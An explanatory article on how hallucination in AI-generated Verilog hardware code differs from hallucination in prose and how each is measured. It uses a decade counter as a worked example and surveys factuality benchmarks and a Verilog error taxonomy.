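# Hallucination in AI-generated hardware code: how it differs from hallucination in prose, and how it is measured

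## Hardware description languages and the meaning of "hallucination"

A hardware description language (HDL) is a computer language whose code describes an electronic circuit rather than a sequence of instructions. The best known are Verilog, which dates from 1984, its extension SystemVerilog, and VHDL. Language models now write code in these languages, and research on this has grown quickly. *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reviews 102 papers, including one from 2020 and 66 from 2025.

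When a model gets a circuit wrong, the code often has sensible names and a tidy layout, and it often compiles, but it describes a different circuit from the one the engineer asked for. Researchers call this hallucination, a term borrowed from work on machine-written prose, where it means something slightly different. Understanding the hardware meaning requires some knowledge of Verilog.

### What Verilog code describes

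The basic unit of a Verilog design is the module, a named block of circuitry with a list of ports. The ports are the signals that connect the module to its surroundings, and most are either inputs or outputs. Inside the module, wires carry values from one part to another. A wire has no memory, so its value is whatever the circuitry at its source produces at that moment. A register holds one or more bits until it loads a new value, normally on a clock edge. The clock is a signal that alternates between 0 and 1 at a steady rate, and its rising edge is the instant it goes from 0 to 1. A flip-flop is the one-bit building block of a register.

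Logic without memory is combinational. For example, the line `assign y = a & b;` describes an AND gate, whose output `y` depends only on the current values of `a` and `b`. Clocked logic (also called sequential logic) contains registers, so its output also depends on what happened earlier. An adder can be purely combinational, but a counter needs registers to store its current count. Models usually write Verilog at the register-transfer level (RTL), which describes a circuit as a set of registers plus the combinational logic that computes their next values at each clock edge.

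In lecture slides for the University of California, Davis, Baas points out that all circuits operate independently and concurrently, as one would expect of transistors and wires. Reading a module from top to bottom as a series of steps, as a Python or C programmer would, is therefore misleading. Robucci, teaching at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, describes a small selector circuit with four gates, each written on its own line, and notes that the order of the lines does not matter. All four gates exist at once and respond continuously to their inputs. Larger blocks of code are also concurrent. If two blocks wait for the same clock edge, both act on it, and the language does not fix which one a simulator runs first.

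### A correct decade counter

A decade counter is about the smallest circuit that shows all of this. Its specification calls for a 4-bit counter that goes up by one on each rising clock edge when enabled, returns to 0 after 9, and clears immediately when an active-low asynchronous reset goes low. Here is a correct version in Verilog.

```verilog
module decade_counter (
  input            clk, rst_n, en,
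  output reg [3:0] q);

  always @(posedge clk or negedge rst_n)
    if (!rst_n)       q <= 4'd0;
    else if (en)
      if (q == 4'd9)  q <= 4'd0;
      else            q <= q + 4'd1;
endmodule
```

The first line names the module. The `input` line lists the clock, reset and enable signals. By convention, the ending `_n` marks an active-low signal, which takes effect at 0.

In the `output` line, `[3:0]` makes `q` four bits wide, enough for any value from 0 to 15. The keyword `reg` can mislead newcomers. It marks a signal that gets its value inside an `always` block, but such a signal does not necessarily become a register in the finished circuit, according to the University of Washington lecture notes *Sequential Verilog*. Here `q` does become a register, because the block waits for a clock edge.

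The `always` line makes the block run on a rising edge of the clock (`posedge clk`) or a falling edge of the reset (`negedge rst_n`). The part of the line in parentheses is the sensitivity list.

The code then tests the reset. The exclamation mark means "not", so `!rst_n` is true when the reset is at 0, and `q` then becomes `4'd0`, a four-bit zero in decimal. Because this test comes first, it overrides everything below it. Without a reset, the counter would never start counting in simulation, because a simulator initially sets `q` to X, its symbol for an unknown value, and an unknown value plus one is still unknown.

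When the reset is 1, `else if (en)` allows the counter to change only while the enable is 1. The code has no branch for an enable of 0 because a register keeps its old value when it receives no new one. The test `q == 4'd9` makes the counter return to 0 after 9. Without that test, the counter would run to 15 before returning to 0, because four bits cannot hold 16. The last `else` adds 1 to the counter, and `endmodule` ends the description.

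A short run of the counter, starting from 8, looks like this:

| Event | `rst_n` | `en` | `q` before | `q` after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising clock edge | 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Rising clock edge | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Rising clock edge | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rising clock edge | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reset falls between clock edges | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rising clock edge | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### Assignments and resets

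This code has two features in which changing a few characters can produce a different circuit, even though the code still compiles.

The arrow `<=` is the non-blocking assignment. On a clock edge, a simulator evaluates the right-hand sides of the non-blocking assignments using the old values, then updates the left-hand sides at the end of that time step. The plain equals sign `=` is the blocking assignment, which takes effect before the next statement in the block runs. Real flip-flops behave like non-blocking assignments because they all sample their inputs together on a shared clock edge.

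*Nonblocking Assignments in Verilog Synthesis, Coding Styles That Kill!* (Cummings, 2000) shows how the choice between blocking (`=`) and non-blocking (`<=`) assignments affects a chain of three registers that should pass a value along by one place per clock edge. Written as `q1 = d; q2 = q1; q3 = q2;`, the code sends the input straight to the last output on a single edge, and the resulting hardware has one register instead of three. Using `<=` in the same three lines makes the chain work. Giving each blocking assignment its own `always` block also produces the right hardware, but the simulation may be wrong because the Verilog standard lets a simulator run the blocks in any order, a problem engineers call a race condition. Only one of the paper's four blocking versions is sure to simulate correctly, compared with all four non-blocking versions.

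The decade counter would still work with `=` if it stood alone, with one block assigning one register. But if another clocked block read `q` on the same edge, it could get either the old count or the new one, depending on the order in which the simulator ran the blocks. The usual rule, also taught in university courses, is therefore to use non-blocking assignments for clocked logic and blocking assignments for combinational logic inside an `always` block.

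The other feature is the reset. An asynchronous reset acts as soon as its signal changes, whereas a synchronous reset waits for the next clock edge. *Asynchronous & Synchronous Reset Design Techniques* (Cummings, Mills and Golson, 2003) explains that in Verilog the difference depends on the sensitivity list. Deleting `or negedge rst_n` from the counter makes the same `if (!rst_n)` describe a synchronous reset. The counter still counts, and it still clears if the reset is low at a clock edge. But a reset pulse that starts and ends between two clock edges has no effect, and neither does a reset while the clock is off, as it is at times in designs that stop the clock to save power.

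Neither style is a mistake in itself. Two of the three engineers had favoured asynchronous resets in an earlier paper, and after more analysis the group described itself as more neutral. A synchronous reset is an error in the decade counter only because the specification requires an asynchronous one. (The active-low part is common practice too, and it has a physical reason. According to the hardware-design blog ZipCPU (2018), a chip can begin to reset before it has enough power to drive a reset signal high across the whole design.)

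Even a correct counter module depends on the surrounding circuit to release its asynchronous reset safely. If the reset returns to 1 too close to a clock edge, a flip-flop may become metastable, hovering between 0 and 1 before settling unpredictably. Cummings and colleagues therefore say every chip with an asynchronous reset should include a synchronizer, a pair of flip-flops that aligns the release of the reset with the clock.

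### From specification to chip

The one-sentence description of the counter is its specification, the statement of what the circuit must do. For larger designs, the specification may run to many pages of prose, tables, diagrams and waveforms. An engineer, or now a language model, turns it into RTL code. A simulator runs that code while a testbench drives the inputs and checks the outputs, and engineers alternate between coding and simulation until the results look right. Synthesis then translates the RTL into logic gates and registers, and other tools place these on the silicon and route the connections between them. After checks on the physical layout, the design goes to manufacture. Yang, Zheng and colleagues count seven phases and locate Verilog generation mainly in the first three: specification, RTL design and functional verification. Synthesis does not catch a misread specification,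 because it translates whatever circuit the code describes.

### What "hallucination" means in research on prose

In computing, the word "hallucination" was first used in a positive sense. According to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), it referred in computer vision to useful invention, such as filling in the missing parts of an image. It was first applied to errors in text in machine translation, where, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarization then used it for anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true.

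What these uses share is a source. The definition that Ji and colleagues call the most inclusive and standard is "generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". They distinguish two kinds:

- An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. In their example, an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary puts it in 2021.
- An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. The same article does not mention Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, and a summary reports that they have started.

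An extrinsic addition may well be true and even helpful, so Ji and colleagues distinguish faithfulness (agreement with the source) from factuality (agreement with the world).

When people began asking chatbots questions without supplying a document, the "source" came to include world knowledge, and the meaning of "hallucination" broadened as well. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) both divide hallucinations into factuality and faithfulness errors. A factuality error is a false statement about the world, such as that the capital of Saudi Arabia is Dammam. A faithfulness error is an output that contradicts or departs from the input it was meant to follow. Alansari and Luqman count a full paragraph given in response to a request for a one-sentence summary as a faithfulness error, and such an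 answer is wrong even if every statement in it is true. They also include answers that alter facts in a supplied text and reasoning that contradicts itself.

An answer can be true but unfaithful to its source. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document stating that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. Asked where the games took place according to the document, a model answers Paris. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 may also name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, an answer that was false by late 2024 but consistent with its training data. Bang and colleagues conclude that factuality errors should not count as hallucinations, and they redefine "extrinsic" to mean inconsistent with the training data. The older sense is more useful for code because an engineer who asks for a counter cares much more about whether it matches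 the specification than whether it resembles the training data.

Liu and colleagues try to unite these usages under one definition. Suppose a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked for his address replies that Holmes is fictional and has none. A researcher on summarization would call that reply a hallucination, but a researcher on factual questions would not. Under the proposed definition, an evaluator must specify a reference world *W*, which fixes what is true, the part of *W* that the model can see, and a conflict policy *P* for cases where sources disagree. A truth function *T* then labels each claim *c* in the output as true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination, relative to *W* and *P*, if *T* labels at least one claim false. Besides the real world, *W* can be a source document, a database, a state machine or an executable program.

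That carries over fairly directly to circuits. For the decade counter, the reference is the specification, and a circuit that goes from 9 to 10 conflicts with it just as the summary with the wrong year conflicts with its article. Generating Verilog means turning a specification into code, so the task supplies the reference. *HAVEN* (Yang, Teng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for reducing hallucinations in Verilog, starts from the broad meaning, information "not grounded in reality", but most of the examples it lists are departures from a prompt. In one, the prompt calls for an asynchronous reset, but the model's code begins with `always@(posedge clk)`, which is legal Verilog but describes the wrong circuit because it leaves the reset out of the sensitivity list.

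In hardware code, "hallucination" mostly means specification mismatch, a difference between what the generated circuit does and what the specification requires. Researchers who study prose would call this a faithfulness error, though there is disagreement about whether every bug counts as a hallucination.

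## How errors in hardware code differ from false statements in prose

A biography with one false date is still useful, but a decade counter with one wrong comparison no longer counts correctly. The two can look equally close to correct because nearly every word in both is right.

The false date comes from a test in *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), in which three commercial AI systems wrote short biographies of 183 people and freelancers compared them with Wikipedia. PerplexityAI, which pairs a language model with a search engine, wrote that Glover Teixeira, a mixed martial artist, became an American citizen on November 25th, 2023, but Wikipedia gives November 2020. PerplexityAI's biographies averaged about 41 separate facts, so one of average length with only this mistake would still give the reader about 40 true ones.

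The correct decade counter returns to 0 when `q == 4'd9`. Suppose a model writes this instead:

```verilog
if (q > 4'd9)  q <= 4'd0;
else           q <= q + 4'd1;
```

Nine is not greater than nine, so the counter continues to 10 before returning to 0. The code compiles, and after a reset it counts correctly from 0 to 9, but it has eleven states instead of ten. If it runs beside a correct counter with the enable at 1, the two agree for ten clock cycles, disagree for the next hundred, and then repeat this pattern. The faulty counter shows the right number about 9% of the time, and a circuit that used it to divide a clock frequency by ten would run about 9% slow.

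The size of a coding error doesn't reliably predict how much damage it does. Suppose a counter should run from 0 to 9 and reset when `count == 9`. If `!=` replaces `==`, the counter never leaves 0. If `>=` replaces it, the counter still works correctly, because it starts from 0 and never goes above 9.

### The world and the specification

Teixeira's date is wrong because it doesn't match what happened, and no change to the prompt would make it true. The comparison is wrong only because the specification requires something else, as is a synchronous reset in the same counter.

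In practice, people who score the accuracy of prose need a reference text to check it against. Min and colleagues used Wikipedia, so they scored whether Wikipedia supports a statement, which can differ from whether the statement is true. They also examined 30 of PerplexityAI's statements that the freelancers had marked as unsupported. In one case Wikipedia contradicted itself, and in three the freelancers had made a mistake.

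A specification defines what counts as correct, so it cannot be wrong about the counter in the way Wikipedia can be wrong about Teixeira. It can still be vague, contradict itself, or describe a circuit the customer did not want, so code can be faithful to the specification and still be useless.

### Partial credit

Long answers usually mix true and false statements, often within one sentence. In ChatGPT's biographies a sentence held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences were mixtures. Min and colleagues therefore split each biography into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. A language model proposed the split and human annotators revised it. Other annotators then labelled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant. For a response *y* and a knowledge source *C*, the score is

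*f*(*y*) = (number of atomic facts in *y* that *C* supports) / (number of atomic facts in *y*)

A model's FActScore is the average of *f* over the prompts it answers, so refusals do not count against it. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. Those systems are long out of date, but the method is still in use. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, has the same formula and assumptions. Both assume that every fact matters equally, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong cause of death. The score also ignores what a biography leaves out, so a biography of two safe sentences can score 100%.

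Even so, partial credit makes sense here. Min and colleagues give an example of two biographies that score 66.7% and 10%. A stricter rule, under which one unsupported fact sinks the whole text, would give both of them zero, although a reader is much better off with the first. Most facts in a biography stand on their own, so a reader can cross out the false ones and keep the rest. (Not all of them do. Some facts were irrelevant because they depended on an earlier false one, and accuracy fell towards the end of the biographies, which Min and colleagues put down partly to errors that spread.)

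An error in a circuit is hard to separate from the correct parts. The faulty counter would score 89% by line, since eight of its nine lines are correct. It would score four out of five by requirement, since it is four bits wide, counts up, obeys its enable and resets properly, but does not return to 0 after 9. The second score at least helps an engineer find the fault. But any circuit that reads `q` still gets the wrong number most of the time, and the correct reset does not help. Code benchmarks therefore normally count code as correct only if it passes every test.

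### Short questions and the option to abstain

The other common way to score factuality uses questions with short answers. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, presented SimpleQA, a set of questions that each have a single indisputable answer. They collected the questions adversarially against GPT-4, looking for ones that were hard for it. A grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The ideal model answers as many questions correctly as possible and does not attempt those on which it has low confidence.

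*SimpleQA Verified* (2025) cut the SimpleQA set to 1,000 questions because some of the reference answers were wrong and the questions leaned towards certain topics. A similar set in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) excludes yes/no questions, which a model can guess, and uses only facts that will not change, such as who was US president in 1995. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

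*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that penalises wrong answers. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and an abstention scores zero, on a scale that runs from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that, at launch, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best scored only slightly above zero.

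A year later, the results are very different. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version that leaves out questions that had become too easy, with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. These numbers imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and left about 9% unanswered or only partly answered. Wrong answers therefore made up more than half of the questions it did not get right, a share that Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, though it is not the most accurate model.

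### Checking, reading and repairing

A person, or a language model used in place of one, usually has to judge whether a statement in prose is true. Min and colleagues paid freelancers about $4 per biography to label the facts, and when two freelancers labelled the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on which system wrote it. An automatic version, in which a language model compares each fact with passages from Wikipedia, estimated the human scores with an error of less than 2%. Min and colleagues used it to score 6,500 biographies, which would have cost $26,000 by hand.

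For a circuit as small as the counter, a computer can check every case. The register has 16 possible values, and the enable and reset have four combinations, so there are 64 cases to check at a clock edge, plus the reset between edges. Repeating the check gives the same result. Larger designs have far too many states for this, so engineers simulate them with selected inputs or use mathematical proof. Either way, someone first has to turn the specification into a testbench, a set of formally stated properties or a trusted reference design. The computer then checks whether the circuit agrees with that translation, which may itself be wrong.

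Neither mistake is easy to see. A false date looks just like a true one, but the reader at least knows which words to look up. The `>` in the counter is a valid operator, so to notice the problem, a reader has to trace the circuit mentally up to 9 and then one step further. A synchronous reset in place of an asynchronous one is even harder to notice, because the mistake is a few missing words in the sensitivity list.

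Syntax errors would be a useful warning that code is wrong, but models rarely make them in the languages they write best. In *CodeHalu*, Tian, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on 105,958 samples of code and found an average syntax error rate of only 0.2%, with seven of the models making none.

As for repairs, correcting the biography means changing a date, and perhaps a sentence or two that depends on it. Correcting the counter takes one operator, but the engineer then has to rerun the tests on the module and on everything that uses its output. And that is the cheap case. Once a factory has made the chip, nobody can edit its wiring, and the choice is between a new version and a workaround in software. (Field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose logic the owner can reconfigure, are an exception.)

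### Whether grading encourages guessing

The most influential recent account of why models state falsehoods, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), is partly about how models are scored. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

Their argument has two halves. The first concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues point out that such a model can also serve as a judge of statements: anything to which it gives more than a certain probability counts as valid. If it is a poor judge, it must also produce errors. In symbols,

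err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is its error rate when judging whether statements are valid, given an even mix of valid statements and random errors. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors, which is tiny for facts like birthdays. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and pretraining tends to keep it small. For facts that follow no pattern, a model's error rate is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

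The second half explains why later training does not remove the problem. Suppose a model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right. Under right-or-wrong grading, answering earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing scores better whenever *p* is above zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for abstaining. The researchers propose telling the model a confidence target *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, which is nine points when *t* is 0.9. The expected score for answering is then *p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*.

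In August 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that it would now instruct models not to abstain. Without that instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%, which made it hard to compare the two models' factual recall. The change makes sense for that purpose, but the benchmark no longer measures whether a model declines to answer when it is unsure.

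The point about grading applies to code almost unchanged. One of the nine benchmarks is SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and passes if its patch passes the unit tests. For a hardware example, suppose the counter's specification asks for "an active-low reset" without saying whether it is asynchronous. A model that puts the chance of an asynchronous reset at 70% can expect 0.7 points for writing one, if the testbench can distinguish the two. A model that instead points out the ambiguity, as a good engineer would, earns nothing. Allowing several attempts rewards guessing even more. If a model's answers split evenly between the two readings and one pass is enough, five attempts succeed 97% of the time without the model ever asking which reset the customer wanted.

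The explanation of where errors come from applies less well to hardware code. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday, but the counter's return to 0 follows from one sentence in the prompt. The wrong comparison in the counter's code is more like another of Kalai and colleagues' examples, in which DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step, spells out the word and counts correctly. A model can make this kind of mistake without being unsure, in which case an option to abstain would not help. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that ambiguous requests fall outside the formal definition of an error in the first half of their argument.

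Artificial Analysis argues that a model should never make up facts, but that attempts which might fail are useful in programming. This is right if a good test checks the code before it is used, because a failed attempt then wastes only one simulator run. The argument is much less convincing when the specification is ambiguous, because a wrong guess passes if the testbench never exercises the ambiguous point or if its writer made the same guess. For hardware code, it therefore seems better to give models credit for spotting a real ambiguity than to penalize every failed attempt heavily.

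How much this matters in practice is unclear. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined 3,120 Python and Java samples by hand and attributed only 1.9% of hallucinations to ambiguous or incomplete requirements. But the annotators attributed a hallucination to the model whenever they saw no obvious flaw in the prompt, and benchmark problems are probably clearer and more complete than most working specifications.

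### Hallucinations or bugs

Those 3,120 samples are also part of a dispute about what "hallucination" should cover. Tian and colleagues define a code hallucination broadly, as code that looks plausible but "cannot execute as expected or fails to meet specified requirements". They detect it by running the code on test cases, and they count crashes as one kind of hallucination.

Tian and colleagues identified four types of hallucination from the failures of 17 models on Python problems. Mapping hallucinations confuse data types or structures, and naming hallucinations refer to variables or modules that do not exist. Resource hallucinations exceed limits such as memory, and logic hallucinations give wrong results or produce incoherent code. Their benchmark contains 8,883 samples from 699 tasks, and average hallucination rates ranged from 33% for GPT-4 to 62% for Gemma-7B. These models are old,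 and the rates are not typical of everyday programming because the benchmark uses tasks on which models had often failed.

Liu and colleagues want "hallucination" to keep some of the meaning it has for prose. They use the term only for an explicit conflict between the code and an established fact, which can come from the requirements, the surrounding code or general knowledge. It is meant to cover a model's failure to recall a fact correctly, and it excludes faulty reasoning, syntax errors and incomplete programs. Because an outside observer cannot tell whether a model failed to recall a fact or reasoned badly from it, they count only conflicts that are immediately obvious.

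Liu and colleagues give the example of a task that defines a number sequence whose value at position 1 is 3. They say a program that sets this value to 1 contains a hallucination. Another program gets the value right but also fails, because it tries to read a later entry in the list before calculating it. They call this a reasoning error.

The categories come from thematic analysis, a method in which people label samples, group the labels and revise the groups as new cases appear. Two experienced programmers labelled the first 500 samples and ten annotators labelled the rest, which took about 300 hours in all. They found 1,212 hallucinated snippets and sorted them into three primary categories and 12 specific ones. Conflicts with the requirements made up 39.6%, conflicts with outside knowledge (mostly about libraries and projects) made up 34.9%, and inconsistencies within the code, such as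 undefined variables, made up 25.5%.

Other researchers define hallucination in code differently. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, started from code that failed its tests and counted poor style and security problems as hallucinations. They too found that conflicts with the requirements were the most common type in all six models they studied. The survey *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (2025) includes syntactic problems, which Liu and colleagues leave out. Several groups that Liu and colleagues cite study much the same failures but call them bugs.

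Four versions of the decade counter show how the two main definitions come apart. The verdicts in the last column involve some judgement.

| Version of the counter | Meets the specification? | Hallucination for Tian and colleagues? | Hallucination for Liu and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to 0 after 12 | No | Yes | Yes, it contradicts a stated value |
| Tests `q > 4'd9` and reaches 10 | No | Yes | Probably not, a reasoning error |
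| Has no enable logic | No | Yes | Probably not, an incomplete program |
| Works, but contains a useless statement | Yes | No | Yes, an inconsistency within the code |

The definition of hallucination greatly affects the measured rate. Of Liu and colleagues' 3,120 samples, 1,962 were faulty, but 899 of those contained no hallucination in the narrow sense. Another 71 contained a hallucination but still worked. The hallucination rate is therefore 36% under the narrow definition and about 63% if every faulty program counts. Comparing published rates is of little use unless they use the same definition.

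The type of error also affects which remedies people try. If a model lacks a fact, the fact can be added to the prompt. In a small check on one model, Liu and colleagues added relevant project code to the prompts, and the number of samples with library or project hallucinations fell from seven to two. Extra facts would be of little help if a model had read "after 9" correctly and then chosen the wrong operator.

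The broad definition is weak because it makes "hallucination" mean little more than "failed the tests". But the narrow one leaves out the counter that reaches 10, which matters to a chip designer. For hardware, it seems more useful to count every specification mismatch and treat the cause as a separate question.

### Where the contrast with prose weakens

Much of the contrast so far depends on comparing circuits with answers to factual questions. Errors in summaries, like errors in hardware code, are faithfulness errors, because the source document comes with the request, as a specification does. Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of hallucination in prose: conflicts with the input, the model's own earlier text, and facts. Only conflicts with facts require knowledge of the world to detect.

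Prose can also be graded all-or-nothing. In a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with the company Harvey, judges grade each document against a list of criteria. A document with one material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets all the criteria. Hardware code can sometimes deserve partial credit. Nine working modules out of ten are useful, and one correct counter may be smaller or use less power than another.

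Errors in software resemble errors in hardware code even more closely. A Python function with `>` in place of `==` fails in the same way as the counter. It also compiles, and a test can catch it just as easily. Hardware mostly adds timing errors, such as race conditions between blocks that share a clock edge. Software is also easier to correct after release, since a company can send out a fix the next day. The categories above come from Python and Java, and none of them deals specifically with clock edges, resets or signal widths.

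## The kinds of error models make in Verilog

Yang, Teng and colleagues present a taxonomy of errors in hardware code alongside HAVEN, their system for reducing hallucinations in Verilog. It has three types of error. In a symbolic error, the model misreads a diagram, waveform or table in the prompt. In a knowledge error, it lacks a fact about Verilog or how engineers use it. In a logical error, it reasons badly. Each type has three subtypes, each with an example.

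### Symbolic errors

Engineers often specify a circuit partly in symbols. A state diagram, for instance, describes a finite state machine, a circuit that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them on clock edges. One of the example prompts writes part of such a diagram as text:

```text
A[out=0]-[in==0]->B
A[out=0]-[in==1]->A
```

In state A the output is 0. An input of 0 moves the machine to state B, and an input of 1 keeps it in A. The model's code has the two destinations the wrong way round:

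```verilog
// Wrong
A: if (in) next_state = B;
   else    next_state = A;

// Right
A: if (in) next_state = A;
   else    next_state = B;
```

The wrong version contains every state and signal in the diagram, so a quick look is unlikely to reveal the problem.

A waveform shows how signals change over time. In the second example, `a` takes the values 0, 1, 0, 1 while `b` takes 0, 0, 1, 1. The correct circuit is an AND gate, `a & b`, but the model writes `a + b`. If the output is one bit wide, it keeps only the lowest bit of the sum and gives 0, 1, 1, 0 instead of 0, 0, 0, 1, which is wrong in three of the four steps.

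The third example is a truth table, which lists the output for each combination of inputs. The model writes an OR gate instead of the AND gate the table describes, even though the table shows an output of 0 when only `a` is 1.

### Knowledge errors

In the decade counter, the model left `or negedge rst_n` out of the sensitivity list, which made the reset synchronous instead of asynchronous. Yang, Teng and colleagues call this a misunderstanding of Verilog-specific attributes, a subtype that also covers choosing the wrong clock edge.

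Another subtype is broken syntax. For example, a model asked for a 4-bit adder begins with `def adder_4bit()`, which is how a Python function starts, instead of `module`, the keyword that starts a Verilog design.

In the last subtype, the model breaks a design convention. A conventional state machine has a register for the current state, logic that works out the next state, and logic for the output. In the example, the model assigns directly to `state` in the code that should set `next_state`.

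### Logical errors

One prompt asks for an output that is 1 when `a` and `b` are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The model handles only the first half:

```verilog
// Wrong
case ({a, b})
  2'b11: out = 1;
endcase

// Right
case ({a, b})
  2'b11:   out = 1;
  default: out = 0;
endcase
```

The braces join the two inputs into a two-bit value, and `2'b11` means that both bits are 1. For the other three combinations, the wrong version doesn't assign a value to `out`, so `out` keeps its previous value. Synthesis then adds a latch, a memory element without a clock, to a circuit that should have no memory. Once both inputs have been 1 at the same time, the output stays at 1 permanently.

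The other two subtypes are wrong expressions and failure to follow logic stated in the prompt. Given a prompt for "a plus b, then or c", the model writes `(a + c) & b` instead of `(a + b) | c`. Given a prompt with the condition `a == 0 && b == 0`, the model replaces "and" with "or", so the first branch also catches inputs meant for later branches.

The error that lets the decade counter reach 10 also fits here as a wrong expression, because the model writes `q > 4'd9` instead of `q == 4'd9`.

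Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) give almost the same example in *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?*, where a counter should go from 0 to 9 but the model tests for `cnt >= 10`. They class this as a solvable error, meaning the same model gets the problem right on at least one other attempt.

### A test with symbolic inputs

Yang, Teng and colleagues picked 44 tasks from VerilogEval-Human, a benchmark of 156 hand-written Verilog problems, to test how well models read symbols. The symbols are all typed as text, not shown as images. RTLCoder and OriGen, in the table below, are open models trained for Verilog.

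| Model | Truth tables (of 10) | Waveforms (of 13) | State diagrams (of 21) | All 44 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTLCoder | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 (15.9%) |
| OriGen | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 (22.7%) |
| GPT-4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 (22.7%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 15 (34.1%) |
| HAVEN, 7 billion parameters | 6 | 4 | 11 | 21 (47.7%) |

HAVEN solved about twice as many tasks as GPT-4, which costs far more to run. But nearly all of its lead comes from truth tables and state diagrams. On waveforms, it solved only one more task than any other model, which could easily be luck.

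### A remedy for each type

HAVEN addresses symbolic errors by rewriting the prompt before generating any code. A language model first checks the prompt for symbols. An ordinary parser then turns any truth tables or waveforms into sentences such as "If a=0, b=0, then out=0". State diagrams are less regular, so the language model translates those. It also adds a module header if the prompt lacks one. The same pre-trained model then writes the Verilog from the new prompt.

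This helps less with waveforms, perhaps because the model must still infer which circuit would produce a waveform after reading it. A waveform shows a circuit's behavior only for a few moments, whereas a complete truth table fully defines a combinational circuit.

The remedy for the other two types is training data. Yang, Teng and colleagues collected about 550,000 Verilog samples from GitHub and had GPT-3.5 write an instruction for each, which left about 43,000 valid pairs of instruction and code. These instructions didn't sound much like an engineer's, so the researchers assembled examples to imitate from textbooks and their own work, covering topics such as counters, state machines and reset styles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote the matching instructions in the style of these examples, producing 14,000 pairs meant to teach knowledge. A compiler filtered out broken code but could not check whether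 the remaining code matched its instruction.

The data for logical errors came from scripts that generated logical expressions with their input and output values and put them into templates. GPT-3.5 then varied the wording by up to ten words. The process produced another 5,000 pairs.

An ablation study tested the remedies separately and together on all 156 problems, using three small open models. The main measure was pass@1, the estimated chance that a single answer passes the tests. Rewriting the symbols alone added 3.6 percentage points on average, and the extra training data alone added 12.3. Combining them produced a larger gain than either alone.

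The overall gain of 3.6 points understates how much the rewriting helps, because most of the 156 problems contain no symbols to rewrite. The gain equals between five and six problems, and if they were all among the 44 symbolic tasks, the gain on those tasks would be about 13 points.

A separate test on those 44 tasks supports the same conclusion, once an apparent misprint is corrected. The test ran three commercial models with and without the rewritten prompts. The row labels in the results are almost certainly swapped. As printed, they show that rewriting made all three models worse, but the accompanying text says it helped, and the scores labelled "with" rewriting for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 match their scores in the main test. With the labels corrected, rewriting raised GPT-4 from 10 tasks to 15, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 from 15 to 20, and GPT-4o mini from 10 to 14. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 came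 within one task of HAVEN without any of HAVEN's training.

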